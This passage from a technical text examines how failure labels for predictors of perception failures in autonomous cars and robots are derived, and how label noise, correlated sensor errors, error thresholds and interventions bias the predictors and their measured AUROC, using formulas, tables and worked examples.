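Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have led to a crash. A nervous driver may take over when a calm one would not, so the same scene can get either label. In one of his recordings, the car planned a lane change several times without completing it, and the driver finally took over. The cause may have been perception repeatedly losing a car in the next lane or the planner failing to settle on a maneuver, but the label is the same in either case.

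The runway labels have a similar flaw. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and heading outwards at 28 degrees leaves the runway in about 0.2 seconds, even if the network estimates its position perfectly. Computing a second tube with the true position in place of the estimate would separate such failures from those caused by perception error. In states inside the first tube but outside the second, better perception would have kept the aircraft on the runway.

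**Injecting the error.** *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) injects perception errors into recordings of real traffic from the nuPlan dataset. A program picks a random spot in the scene, deletes a road user near it, lets a planner choose a path through what remains, and scores that path with the road user back in place. If no road user is near the spot, the program adds one to the scene used for scoring. The score depends mainly on avoiding collisions, then on staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, and less on speed and progress.

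A network trained on these scores classified plans as safe or unsafe with a false positive rate of 8.1% and a false negative rate of 8.5%. It ran 42 times a second, fast enough for use on the road. It needs the position of the overlooked road user as input, so another monitor has to find the perception error first. The deleted road users are also chosen at random, whereas a real detector more often misses those that are small or half hidden.

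A low score still doesn't prove that perception was to blame, because the planner may drive badly even when it knows about everyone. To find out, a program could run the planner twice and compare

Δ = J(plan made on the true scene) − J(plan made on the perceived scene),

where J is the safety score and both plans face the true scene. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the missing road user caused most of the danger. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, the planner was the main problem.

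For end-to-end planners, researchers can also correct an error and see whether the planned path changes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes reading models' predictions about surrounding vehicles from their internal features and replacing the wrong predictions with correct ones. The planned paths often returned to a safe course. In near-collisions, the models had paid attention to the critical vehicle too late, an error that checking each frame's detections could miss.

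*Asking a model.* *CorrectAD* (2025) prompts a vision-language model to judge whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision, given video from six cameras and the planned path. The model answers yes or no with a confidence score. This is easy to run, but it gives only the model's opinion, while the other two methods test the cause by experiment. All three categories also describe the scene, so none of them covers a collision in which perception was correct and the planner chose a bad path.

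### Errors without consequences

Most perception errors do no harm at the time. A detector can miss a hundred pedestrians on the pavement when only one of them steps into the road. The driver takes over for that one, and the other 99 errors are labeled as successes in the training data.

If perception errors were the only cause of failures, the chance of a failure label would be

P(failure label | x) = P(error | x) · P(harm | error, x).

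Suppose perception fails in 30% of cases on a dark, empty road, and 2% of those errors cause harm. At a busy crossing it fails in 3% of cases, but half of those errors cause harm. If only harmful errors are labeled as failures, the labels appear at rates of 0.6% on the road and 1.5% at the crossing. The predictor then ranks the crossing as riskier, although perception fails ten times as often on the dark road. That ranking helps a planner decide when to slow down, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know where the detector needs more training data.

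Reachability labels depend less on chance than labels based on how a single run ended, because they follow from the aircraft's state and the simulated conditions (runway, time of day and weather). They also depend on the time horizon, so an aircraft that would drift off the runway after nine seconds counts as a success in a calculation that covers eight.

### Accidents that an intervention prevents

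When a driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so even a well-timed takeover records only the driver's judgement that the car might have crashed.

The problem grows once the predictor triggers a fallback. Suppose a fleet would have 100 failures a month, and the predictor catches 86 of them in time for the fallback to prevent them. The logs then contain 14 failures, 86 alarms with no failure after them, and the false alarms, which look the same as those 86. Labelling all these alarms as successes trains the next predictor not to raise an alarm in the scenes that needed one. Labelling them all as failures mislabels the false alarms. Discarding them leaves only the failures that the old predictor missed, so the new one may fail to detect the kinds that the old one caught.

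Counting each alarm as a prevented accident would also overstate the benefit, because many alarms, like most of those on the forest drone, probably do not precede a crash.

Avoiding a route similarly hides whether the robot would have failed there. A robot that predicts failure in a corridor takes another route and collects no new evidence about that corridor, so a false warning can go uncorrected. To compare their planner with the best possible routes, Rabiee and colleagues had to send the simulated car down each stretch many times and count how often it failed.

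A simulator can run the same scene with and without the fallback, as Gupta and colleagues did with their two tubes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* also lets its monitors trigger the brakes in simulation, and notes that some recent failure detectors have been evaluated only on fixed test sets, which can't show whether a warning is useful.

On real roads, a company can run the predictor on some drives so that it records its alarms but never acts on them. The driver's takeovers then provide labels that the predictor has not influenced. These drives need a safety driver, so they are easy to arrange during testing but much harder once the cars carry passengers without one.

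## How wrong labels change what the predictor learns

Human-drawn boxes, depth cameras, later frames and driver takeovers all produce some wrong failure labels, and the predictor trains on them as if they were right. If every input is equally likely to be mislabeled, the predictor still ranks inputs correctly, though its probabilities are off. If the wrong labels are concentrated on the inputs where the base model fails most, the predictor can learn to rate those inputs as safe.

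### Errors that fall on all inputs alike

Let η(x) be the probability that the base model really fails on input x. Suppose the labelling process marks a correct output as a failure with probability a (the false alarm rate) and a real failure as a success with probability b (the miss rate). For now, we assume a and b are the same for every input.

A recorded failure can come about in two ways. Either the base model failed and the label caught it, with probability (1 − b)η, or the base model was right and the label is a false alarm, with probability a(1 − η). A predictor that fits its training labels perfectly learns the sum:

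η̃(x) = (1 − b)η(x) + a(1 − η(x)) = a + (1 − a − b)η(x).

As long as a + b is less than 1, η̃ rises whenever η rises, so both rank the inputs in the same order. But the probabilities are compressed into the range from a to 1 − b.

With a = 3% and b = 30%, the predictor never learns a probability below 3% or above 70%. An input that fails 2% of the time gets a prediction of 4.3%, and one that fails 90% of the time gets 63%. A planner that slows down when the predicted risk passes 50% would not slow down until the true risk passes 70%. To slow down at a true risk of t, it has to use the cutoff a + (1 − a − b)t, which is 36.5% for t = 50%.

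The effect on the training set is larger than a 3% error rate suggests. Out of 10,000 frames, of which 2% are real failures, these labels give:

| | Labelled failure | Labelled success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model failed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Base model was right | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 434 | 9,566 | 10,000 |

Only 354 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but just 140 of the 434 labelled failures, or 32%, are real.

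A model can still learn well from data with scattered label errors, because the errors average out over many similar inputs. This may be why the detectors that Finkbeiner and colleagues fine-tuned on automatic labels were more accurate than the labels.

### Why a good predictor scores 0.64

Test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. The effect on AUROC depends on α, the share of labelled failures that are really successes (294/434 = 0.677), and β, the share of labelled successes that are really failures (60/9,566 = 0.006). AUROC compares a random labelled failure with a random labelled success. Either one may be mislabelled, so there are four possible pairs. A is the true AUROC.

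| The "failure" is really a | The "success" is really a | Probability of this pair | Chance that the "failure" scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | success | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| success | failure | αβ | 1 − A |
| failure | failure | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| success | success | α(1 − β) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2.

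*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula for a wider family of label errors. In the example, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.316 × 0.95 + 0.342 = 0.64. A perfect predictor would score only 0.66, so 0.64 looks nearly useless but is close to the best possible score on these labels.

When failures are rare, one of the two kinds of label error does much more damage than the other. Throughout the table, the true AUROC is 0.95 and the share of real failures is 2%.

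| False alarm rate a | Miss rate b | Labelled failures that are real | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 74% | 0.83 |
| 3% | 0% | 40% | 0.68 |
| 3% | 30% | 32% | 0.64 |

Missing 30% of the failures barely changes the score, because the 60 hidden failures are few compared with the more than 9,500 successes. A false alarm rate of 3% produces more false failure labels than there are real failures. When failures are common, misses matter more. Most of the radar detections in the recordings by Isele and colleagues were artifacts, and their program's labels had α = 0.10 and β = 0.27. A perfect predictor of artifacts would score 0.82 against those labels.

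Other measures shift too. A predictor that raises an alarm on 80% of the real failures and 5% of the real successes has a recall of only 29% against the labels with a = 3% and b = 30%. Menon and colleagues show that, as with AUROC, the classifier with the lowest mean of its two error rates on the wrong labels also has the lowest on the true ones. They argue that essentially no other measure of yes-or-no decisions has this property, so choosing an alarm cutoff to optimize a different measure generally requires some knowledge of the labels' error rates.

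Comparisons between predictors therefore remain valid but become harder. A true AUROC difference of 0.03 appears as less than 0.01, so a test set large enough to separate two predictors with clean labels may be far too small when some labels are wrong.

### How the ranking can reverse

All this depends on a and b being constant, and none of the labelling methods described so far makes that likely. The Kinect loses glass doors, annotators skip small pedestrians, and a lidar gets few returns from distant cars. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general version, in which both rates depend on the input:

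η̃(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x))η(x).

Suppose a robot's stereo algorithm fails on 50% of wet-glass patches and 10% of shadow patches. The reference is a depth sensor that also has trouble with wet glass, so it hides 90% of the failures there but only 10% of those in shadow. With a = 3% everywhere, the predictor learns

- wet glass: 0.03 + (1 − 0.03 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.065
- shadow: 0.03 + (1 − 0.03 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.117

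The predictor now rates shadows as almost twice as risky as wet glass, although stereo fails five times as often on the glass. More recordings of the same kind would only increase the predictor's confidence in this wrong ranking. In this example, the ranking reverses once the reference misses more than about 80% of the wet-glass failures.

A test on labels from the same reference would not reveal the problem. If half of the patches show wet glass and half show shadow, a predictor that ranks shadow above glass has a true AUROC of 0.26, far below chance, but scores 0.58 on the wrong labels. A predictor with the correct order would score 0.42 on those labels, so a team choosing between the two would pick the worse one.

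Input-dependent errors do not change the best decision at a 50% cutoff if a and b are equal at each input and below one half, as the 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues shows. Alarm cutoffs for rare failures are usually much lower, and the right cutoff on the learned probability then varies with the flip rate at each input. For example, raising an alarm at a true risk of 10% requires a cutoff of 14% where 5% of the labels flip and 34% where 30% flip.

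The same paper proves that wrong labels leave the whole ranking unchanged if they are most common on inputs whose true probability is near one half, and if b − a does not grow as η grows. Human annotators fit this description fairly well, since they make most of their mistakes on ambiguous cases. The wet glass violates the second condition because b − a is 0.87 there and 0.07 in the shadow, so the labels miss failures most often where failures are most common.

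### When the reference fails along with the base model

This pattern is what common-mode failure produces. The miss rate b(x) is the probability that the reference makes the same error as the base model, given that the base model has made it. If two sensors each err with probability p and their errors correlate at ρ, then

b = p + ρ(1 − p).

For p = 5%, b is 5% if the errors are independent and 52.5% if their correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, more than half of the failures get a success label even though the reference is right 95% of the time. A reference's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many failures it will catch.

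The detectors that Cao and colleagues ran on nuScenes show the effect in real data. Suppose a lidar detector supplies the failure labels for a camera detector. If the program counts places where the lidar detector finds nothing as successes, it records as failures only the objects that the camera detector misses and the lidar detector finds.

| Distance | Objects the camera misses | Recorded, if no lidar detection means success | Recorded, among objects the lidar finds |
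|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 22.8% | 33.0% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 26.9% | 47.1% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 18.8% | 49.6% |

In the third column, the farthest objects look safer than those at 10 to 30 m, although the camera misses the farthest ones almost twice as often. In the last column, the program labels only the objects that the lidar detector found. The risks are in the right order again, but the risk beyond 50 m still looks far too low because the objects that lidar finds are also easier for the camera to detect.

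Error sizes suffer in the same way as yes-or-no labels. The differences that Rabiee and Biswas record as errors contain the reference's error as well as the base model's. If the base model's error has a standard deviation σ and the reference's error σ′, the difference has the variance

σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′.

A reference error that is independent of the base model's error and has a standard deviation of 0.3 m hardly matters when the base model's error has a standard deviation of 1 m, since the recorded standard deviation rises only to 1.04 m. But if both errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and a correlation of 0.9, the recorded standard deviation is 0.45 m. If the errors are normally distributed, 2.5% of the base model's errors then appear to exceed 1 m, when 32% actually do.

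When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between sensors' errors matters. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) calculate the effect in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on proving that automated cars perceive their surroundings reliably. Their example is a car that accepts an object only if two of three sensors report it, with a target of one error per billion hours. If the sensors err independently, each may make about 1.5 errors per thousand hours, which roughly 1,000 hours of driving can verify. If they always err together, each sensor must meet the whole car's target, which takes about two billion hours to verify. By their formula, a correlation of just 1% lowers the allowed rate per sensor to about 3 errors per hundred million hours.

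### Failures without a label

Some methods find failures but never confirm a success. Ramanagopal and colleagues' tracking system lists suspected misses, and a driver's takeover marks a few bad moments in a long drive. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey methods for such data in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They point out that an unlabelled sample is either a true negative or a positive that the labelling process did not pick, so learning requires an assumption about how samples come to be labelled or how the two classes are distributed.

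If every recorded failure is real, then a = 0 and the formula becomes η̃(x) = (1 − b(x))η(x). The factor 1 − b(x), called the propensity score, is the chance that a real failure at x gets a label. If this chance is the same for all inputs, a predictor that treats every unlabelled sample as a success still ranks inputs correctly. Menon and colleagues also cover the case where the recorded failures are a separate sample, which is similar to Kuhn's comparison of takeovers with random stretches of driving. If 2% of the random stretches are really failures, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.94.

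The loss is small only if the recorded failures are typical of all failures. Usually the labelling process catches some kinds of failure more often than others, and then the data alone can't separate how often the system fails from how often its failures are labelled. If 5% of wet-glass patches have a failure label, stereo may fail on 5% of them with every failure labelled, or on half of them with one failure in ten labelled.

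Researchers have tried to estimate the propensity score and the failure probability together from the data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports accurate estimates of each example's propensity score. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) fits both quantities at once, and on 20 datasets it did as well as or better than leading methods based on estimating the propensity. For a robot, success would depend on the two quantities varying with different things, for example if the chance of a label depended on the sunlight and the chance of a failure on the floor, but on wet glass the same reflections affect both.

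### Leaving out the doubtful samples

A common response to unreliable labels is to discard them. Whether this biases the predictor depends on the reason for discarding. Suppose the program keeps a real failure at input x with probability k₁ and a real success with probability k₀. Among the remaining samples, the failure probability is

η′ = k₁η / (k₁η + k₀(1 − η)).

If k₁ = k₀, then η′ = η. A program that drops every frame recorded in heavy rain, whether or not the base model failed, does not change the probabilities for the other frames, but the predictor never trains on heavy rain. A program that drops frames in which two estimates disagree removes more failures than successes. The lidar check in *IV-SLAM* does this by discarding frames whose visual pose is wrong.

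| Input | True failure rate η | Share of failures kept | Share of successes kept | Learned rate η′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 50% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Shadow | 20% | 80% | 95% | 17% |

The invented figures in the table reverse the ranking, as the wet glass did. If the ratio k₁/k₀ were the same everywhere, the odds of failure would shrink by the same factor for all inputs and the ranking would stay the same.

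Discarding doubtful samples can make the training labels cleaner, but applying the same filter to the test set can make the reported AUROC too high. Doubtful cases are often the hard ones, so a predictor will usually score better on the samples that remain than it would on the road.

### Undoing the errors with known rates

If a and b are known, the formula can be solved for the true probability:

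η = (η̃ − a) / (1 − a − b).

A program can apply this correction to a finished predictor's output without retraining. In the example with a = 3% and b = 30%, an output of 4.34% becomes 2%. The result is sensitive to a. With a = 4%, the same output becomes 0.5%, and with a = 2% it becomes 3.4%. Changing only b, to 20%, lowers the result from 2% to just 1.7%.

Using a single pair of rates for all inputs rescales the scores but can't fix their order. With a = 3% and b = 30%, the corrected probabilities are 5% for the wet glass and 13% for the shadow. With the right rate for each region, the correction returns the true 50% and 10%, but the glass estimate is sensitive to small errors in the predictor's output because the correction divides by only 0.07. If the predictor outputs 0.055 for wet glass instead of 0.065, the corrected probability falls from 50% to 36%.

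Menon and colleagues propose estimating the rates from the predictor's outputs. Since η̃ runs from a to 1 − b, the lowest output estimates a and the highest estimates 1 − b. This works if the system never fails on some inputs and always fails on others, but a perception system may have no inputs on which it always fails. If it fails only 60% of the time on the worst inputs, the highest output in the example is 43%, so the estimated miss rate is 57% instead of the true 30%. All the corrected probabilities are then 1.7 times too high.

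### Auditing a random sample by hand

People can also estimate the rates by checking a sample of the labels. Checking the labelled failures takes little work. In the example, a reviewer who looks at 200 of them would find about 65 real ones, which is enough to estimate the share of labelled failures that are real to within about three percentage points (one standard error).

The hidden failures are much harder to find. Only 0.63% of the labelled successes are real failures, so 200 checks would probably find one or two, with a 28% chance of finding none. Finding 30 would take about 4,800 checks. A second detector can reduce this work. If it flags 5% of the labelled successes, including 80% of the hidden failures, then one flagged frame in ten is a real failure, and reviewers can find 30 in about 300 checks. They still have to check some unflagged frames at random and weight each failure they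 find by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. Otherwise the estimate leaves out the failures that the second detector also misses.

Checking only the cases where the detector and the reference disagree would leave out common-mode failures, in which both make the same mistake, such as the walking pedestrians in the review by Bogdoll and colleagues. An auditor also needs evidence that the reference did not have. A person who sees only the camera image may miss the same distant pedestrian that the detector missed.

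An audit gives α and β, the two shares in the AUROC formula, which in principle are enough to convert a measured AUROC into a true one, but the conversion magnifies errors. With a measured AUROC of 0.642 and 200 checked failures, one standard error either way puts the true AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00. It is usually better to compute the predictor's AUROC directly on the audited samples, with the same weights, and to use the automatic labels only for training.

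If several people judge each audited sample, the share who call it a failure is a graded label, and these labels can be used to estimate the best performance any predictor could achieve. For n samples with m judgements each, *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives the error in estimating the best attainable AUROC as of the order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3). When m is small, adding more samples therefore soon stops helping.

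### Estimating the truth from several sources

When nobody can check the labels, a statistical model can estimate the true labels together with each source's error rate. Dawid and Skene described such a method in 1979 for combining the judgements of several doctors. The method starts with a guess at the truth for each sample, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each source disagrees with it. It then recomputes the probability of a failure in each sample, giving more weight to the more reliable sources, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

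If nothing else is known, it takes at least three sources to estimate the share of failures and each source's two error rates. With three sources, the model has seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of yes-or-no answers provide seven independent numbers. Two sources provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, applied the model to lane keeping assistance in 13 vehicle models from three manufacturers. They wanted to know how often the dashboard reports that it can't detect the lane markings when the markings really are hard to see. No ground truth exists for this, so they combined three signals for about 37,000 seconds of driving:

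| Signal | Indicates hard-to-see markings when | Share of bad seconds caught | Share of good seconds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard status | it reads "not detected" | 47% | 84% |
| Separate windshield camera | its lane confidence is below 0.5 | 80% | 99% |
| Driver | a strong steering input follows within 3 s | 29% | 94% |

The model estimated that the markings were hard to see in 13% of the seconds. From these figures, it can also calculate the probability that they were hard to see for each pattern of reports. That probability is about 85% if only the windshield camera reports a problem and 6% if only the dashboard does. These probabilities could serve as graded failure labels, whereas a majority vote would have labeled both cases a success.

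The calculation is valid only if the sources' errors are independent given the truth. Yang and colleagues tested how correlated errors between the dashboard and the camera, which both monitor the same road, would change the results. Shared errors make the two agree more often, which inflates their estimated accuracy. Three signals are too few to estimate the correlation, so they set it to 25%, 50% and 100% of its largest possible value. The estimated share of bad seconds that the dashboard caught fell from 47% to 42%, 39% and 45%, respectively.

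They did not vary the correlation between the camera and the driver, which may matter more. In most seconds when only the camera reported a problem, the driver was steering, mainly through sharp turns at low speed. Strong steering was several times as likely after these seconds as after seconds when both systems detected the lane, but the difference disappeared after controlling for road curvature. A bend can therefore lower the camera's confidence and make the driver steer even when the markings are clear, so bends may account for some of the 13%.

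Car makers have tried the same idea on object detection. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019), a model estimates each sensor's error rates, and the dependence between the sensors, from only their outputs. Its input is whether each sensor reports an object in a given area at each moment. On synthetic data, the model recovered the correct rates as long as it adequately described the dependence between the sensors. Berk and colleagues say the main challenge is checking, without a reference, whether it does.

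The estimates are less accurate on real data. In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) found that they had the right order of magnitude but did not match the rates derived from the ground truth. The later Waymo test came closer, but not reliably. The right order of magnitude may be enough for planning a test drive, but not for correcting a predictor, because the correction is so sensitive to a.

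A fourth source makes the independence assumption partly testable. The answers from four sources give 15 independent frequencies, six more than are needed to estimate the nine unknowns, and the extra six can be used to check whether the pattern of agreement fits independent errors. But if a pedestrian is invisible to all four sources, their answers are the same as for an empty road, and only an audit with other evidence can find the mistake.

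## How the error threshold changes what the predictor learns

Even a perfect reference gives only the size of an error. Someone still has to choose the threshold τ above which an error counts as a failure, often by hand. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) searched for simulated rain that makes a car's perception fail. They counted tracking as a failure if a vehicle's estimated position was more than 2 m off, and forecasting as a failure if its predicted final position was more than 15 m off. They say manufacturers and policymakers should set such thresholds in practice.

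### Lane errors between 0.3 and 0.75 m

Advani and colleagues tested how much the choice of threshold matters. Besides the planner discussed earlier, they monitored LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. For each lane the network finds, a program compares the predicted centreline and boundaries with the annotated ones. It places 100 points on each line and averages the distance from every point to the other line, which is called the Chamfer distance. A frame's score is the mean over its matched lanes, and the frame is a failure if the score exceeds 0.5 m.

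The mean score over the 4,439 validation frames was also 0.50 m, so small changes in the threshold relabel many frames. At a threshold of 0.3 m, 80.4% of the frames were failures, compared with 13.8% at 0.75 m. Two thirds of the frames change label between these thresholds, although the images and predicted lanes stay the same.

The ranking was much more stable. Advani and colleagues trained a monitor with the 0.5 m labels and scored it against the labels for each threshold. Its AUROC stayed between 0.703 and 0.781. The monitor had evidently learned something about the size of the error, not only whether it exceeded 0.5 m.

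The share of alarms that are real failures still changes with the error threshold. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 70% of the failures and 30% of the successes. If 80.4% of frames are failures, 91% of its alarms are real failures, but if 13.8% are, only 27% of its alarms are. If training gives failures and successes equal total weight, each failure frame gets 0.24 times the weight of a success frame in the first case and 6.2 times in the second.

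Because Advani and colleagues did not retrain the monitor, their test does not show what a monitor trained at another threshold would learn. In principle the order of the inputs can reverse. Suppose worn markings lead to lane errors with a mean of 0.60 m and a standard deviation of 0.05 m, while roadworks lead to errors with a mean of 0.45 m and a standard deviation of 0.20 m. If the errors are normally distributed, the failure rates are:

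| Threshold | Worn markings | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 100% | 77% |
| 0.5 m | 98% | 40% |
| 0.75 m | 0.1% | 7% |

Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, a predictor trained at 0.5 m learns that worn markings are the greater risk, and one trained at 0.75 m learns the opposite. Both are correct for the threshold used to label their data. Raising the threshold shifts the labeled failures from scenes where perception is always slightly wrong toward scenes where it is occasionally very wrong.

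### Lanes that drop out of the score

The lane score covers only matched lanes. If a road has four lanes and the network finds one to within 0.2 m but misses the other three, the frame scores 0.2 m and counts as a success. If the network finds no lanes, the frame has no score and Advani and colleagues exclude it, so the frames on which the network did worst are missing from the training data and from the reported AUROC. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that their label does not capture missed or extra lanes.

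Under the matching rule, a larger error can turn a failure into a success. A predicted lane and an annotated one form a pair only if a combined distance, computed from the centreline and both boundaries, is below 3 m. A lane shifted sideways reaches that limit at roughly 2 m. If two lanes are each 0.3 m off and a third is 1.8 m off, the mean error is 0.8 m and the frame is a failure. If the third lane is 2.5 m off, it is no longer paired, so the mean excludes it and falls to 0.3 m, and the frame is a success.

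Leaving missed lanes out of the labels can also affect which monitor looks best. With these labels, a monitor that used only the lanes LaneSegNet had drawn reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one that used the network's internal features. Labels that counted missed lanes might favour the internal features, because a lane the network never drew is not in its output.

One remedy is to include frames with no matches and to give every annotated lane without a match a fixed penalty, say 3 m. The penalty is arbitrary, but it stops a lane from improving the score by being further off.

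### Five definitions of failure for one planner

For the planner, Advani and colleagues compared several endpoints on the same driving data. The table shows the results for a monitor that used the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path.

| A frame is a failure if the planned path | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| is on average more than 2 m from the human driver's, or adds a collision | 31.4% | 0.900 | 0.839 |
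| is more than 1 m to the side of the human driver's after 3 s | 31.5% | 0.909 | 0.827 |
| ends in a direction more than 10° from the human driver's | not reported | 0.922 | 0.691 |
| touches the edge of the road where the human driver's does not | 15.3% | 0.818 | 0.454 |
| comes within 1 m of another road user | 12.8% | 0.703 | 0.229 |

The upper three rows measure disagreement with a human driver, and the lower two measure physical danger, which the monitor predicts less well. Part of the difference arises because the monitor's input includes the planned path, from which the upper three labels are computed, but not the positions of other road users and the road edge, which determine the lower two.

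The direction of measurement matters as much as the threshold. With the same limit of 1 m after three seconds, 79.2% of the planned paths were too far from the human driver's path along the road, and 31.5% were too far to the side. At 50 km/h, a car that follows the same line but is 0.07 seconds behind is 1 m off. A label based on the plain distance between two paths therefore largely reflects small differences in speed.

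The heading endpoint has the highest AUROC in the table, but as mentioned earlier, the driving command alone reaches 0.795. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 20% of the frames are turns, of which 40% are failures, and 4% of the frames on straight roads are failures. A monitor that raises an alarm on every turn catches 71% of the failures and gives false alarms on 13.5% of the successes. With a single yes-or-no signal,

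AUROC = ½ + (R − F)/2 = ½ + (0.714 − 0.135)/2 = 0.79,

where R is the share of failures with an alarm and F the share of successes with one. Yet this monitor can't tell a good turn from a bad one.

The 10° threshold produces this effect because a planned path on a straight road rarely deviates that far. A lower threshold would add failures on straight roads, and the driving command would probably predict them less well. The sideways endpoint definition has a milder form of the same problem, counting 24.7% of nearly straight paths as failures, compared with 52.5% of sharply curved ones. On the curved paths, the best monitor reaches an AUROC of only about 0.70. Advani and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on several failure definitions and within each driving situation.

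### Errors close to the threshold

A small error in the reference matters most when the base model's error is close to τ. If the reference adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ to the measured error, the probability of a failure label at a true error e is

P(z̃ = 1 | e) = Φ((e − τ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 1 m and σ = 0.1 m:

| True error | Chance of a failure label | Chance that the label is wrong |
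|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m | 2% | 2% |
| 0.90 m | 16% | 16% |
| 0.95 m | 31% | 31% |
| 1.05 m | 69% | 31% |
| 1.20 m | 98% | 2% |

Noise in the reference creates more false failures than false successes, because small errors are usually more common than large ones. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25 m. Of 10,000 outputs, 183 are more than 1 m off. The noise turns about 23 of these into labelled successes and about 38 successes into labelled failures. So 19% of the 198 labelled failures are actually successes, even though the reference is accurate to 10 cm.

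These mistakes do less harm than the input-independent label noise in the previous section, which can mark a perfect output as a failure. Nearly all the false failures here have true errors above 0.8 m, so the predictor learns to raise an alarm for outputs with errors just below the threshold.

Annotation errors produce more wrong labels when more samples lie near the threshold. In the lane data, two thirds of the frames lie between 0.3 and 0.75 m. If they were spread evenly over that range, and annotation errors shifted the frame scores with a standard deviation of only 5 cm, about 6% of all frames would have the wrong label at a threshold of 0.5 m. A team can leave samples close to the threshold out of the training data but should keep them in the test data.

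### A threshold from the braking distance

The control task can determine the threshold. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider a car that drives at constant speed and brakes fully when the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle falls below a limit c. If the car needs a distance b to stop, it can tolerate an overestimate of at most c − b.

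At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and with a deceleration of 6 m/s², the stopping distance is

b = v²/(2a) = 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m.

With a margin of 2 m, the car brakes when the estimate reaches 20.75 m. The table compares the outcome with the usual symmetric label, which marks any error above 1 m as a failure.

| Error of the estimate | True distance when braking starts | Outcome | Symmetric 1 m label |
|---|---|---|---|
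| 3 m too near | 23.75 m | stops 5 m short | failure |
| 1.5 m too near | 22.25 m | stops 3.5 m short | failure |
| 0.5 m too far | 20.25 m | stops 1.5 m short | success |
| 1.5 m too far | 19.25 m | stops 0.5 m short | failure |
| 2.5 m too far | 18.25 m | hits the obstacle at 9 km/h | failure |

Three of the four failure labels come from drives that end safely. If the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 m, a 1 m threshold labels 32% of the estimates as failures, but only 2.3% overestimate the distance by more than 2 m. The predictor is then trained on about 14 labelled failures for every dangerous one.

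The symmetric label can also mark failures more often in the less dangerous condition. Suppose fog makes the estimates 1.5 m too near on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a dark wall makes them 1 m too far, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. The symmetric label marks 84% of the fog images and 50% of the wall images as failures. But the fog almost never causes a collision, while 7.7% of the estimates for the wall are more than 2 m too far.

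The 2 m tolerance for this car assumes a continuous stream of estimates. With ten estimates a second, the car travels 1.5 m between two of them, so the usable tolerance is 0.5 m. If the car can brake at only 5.5 m/s² on a damp road, the stopping distance grows to 20.45 m and the tolerance shrinks to 0.3 m, even with continuous estimates. The tolerance also depends on speed and distance. For example, estimating 70 m for an obstacle at 60 m does not yet change what the car does.

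Another advantage of a one-sided label is that its failure rate can be converted into a collision rate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a road with fewer than one stationary obstacle per 100 km. If the estimate is still above the braking limit at the last usable moment in fewer than one approach in 1,000, the car collides less than once per 100,000 km. The rate of errors above 1 m in either direction can't be converted this way.

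Underestimated distances are harmless only with regard to the obstacle ahead. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim et al., 2022) concludes that they reduce performance without causing direct collisions, whereas overestimates need a strict bound. In the simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), distances 20% too long delayed braking by 0.5 seconds on average in motorway scenarios. Distances that were too short led to 46.2% more emergency braking and cut the average speed by 8.1% in stop-and-go traffic. A car that brakes hard without reason may be hit from behind, so a predictor for a whole vehicle also needs a label for underestimates, with its own, looser threshold.

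### Perception contracts

The braking example is a simple case of a perception contract, a bound on the perception error under which a safety proof holds for the whole control loop. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives the formal definition. Let R be a set of safe states, g the controller and F the function that calculates the next state of the vehicle from its current state and the control command. The contract assigns to each true state y a set M(y) of permitted outputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

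- **Correctness.** If y is in R and the controller receives any output ŷ from M(y), the next state F(y, g(ŷ)) is also in R.
- **Conformance.** In every state in R, and in all the conditions considered, the output f(x) of the base model lies in M(y).

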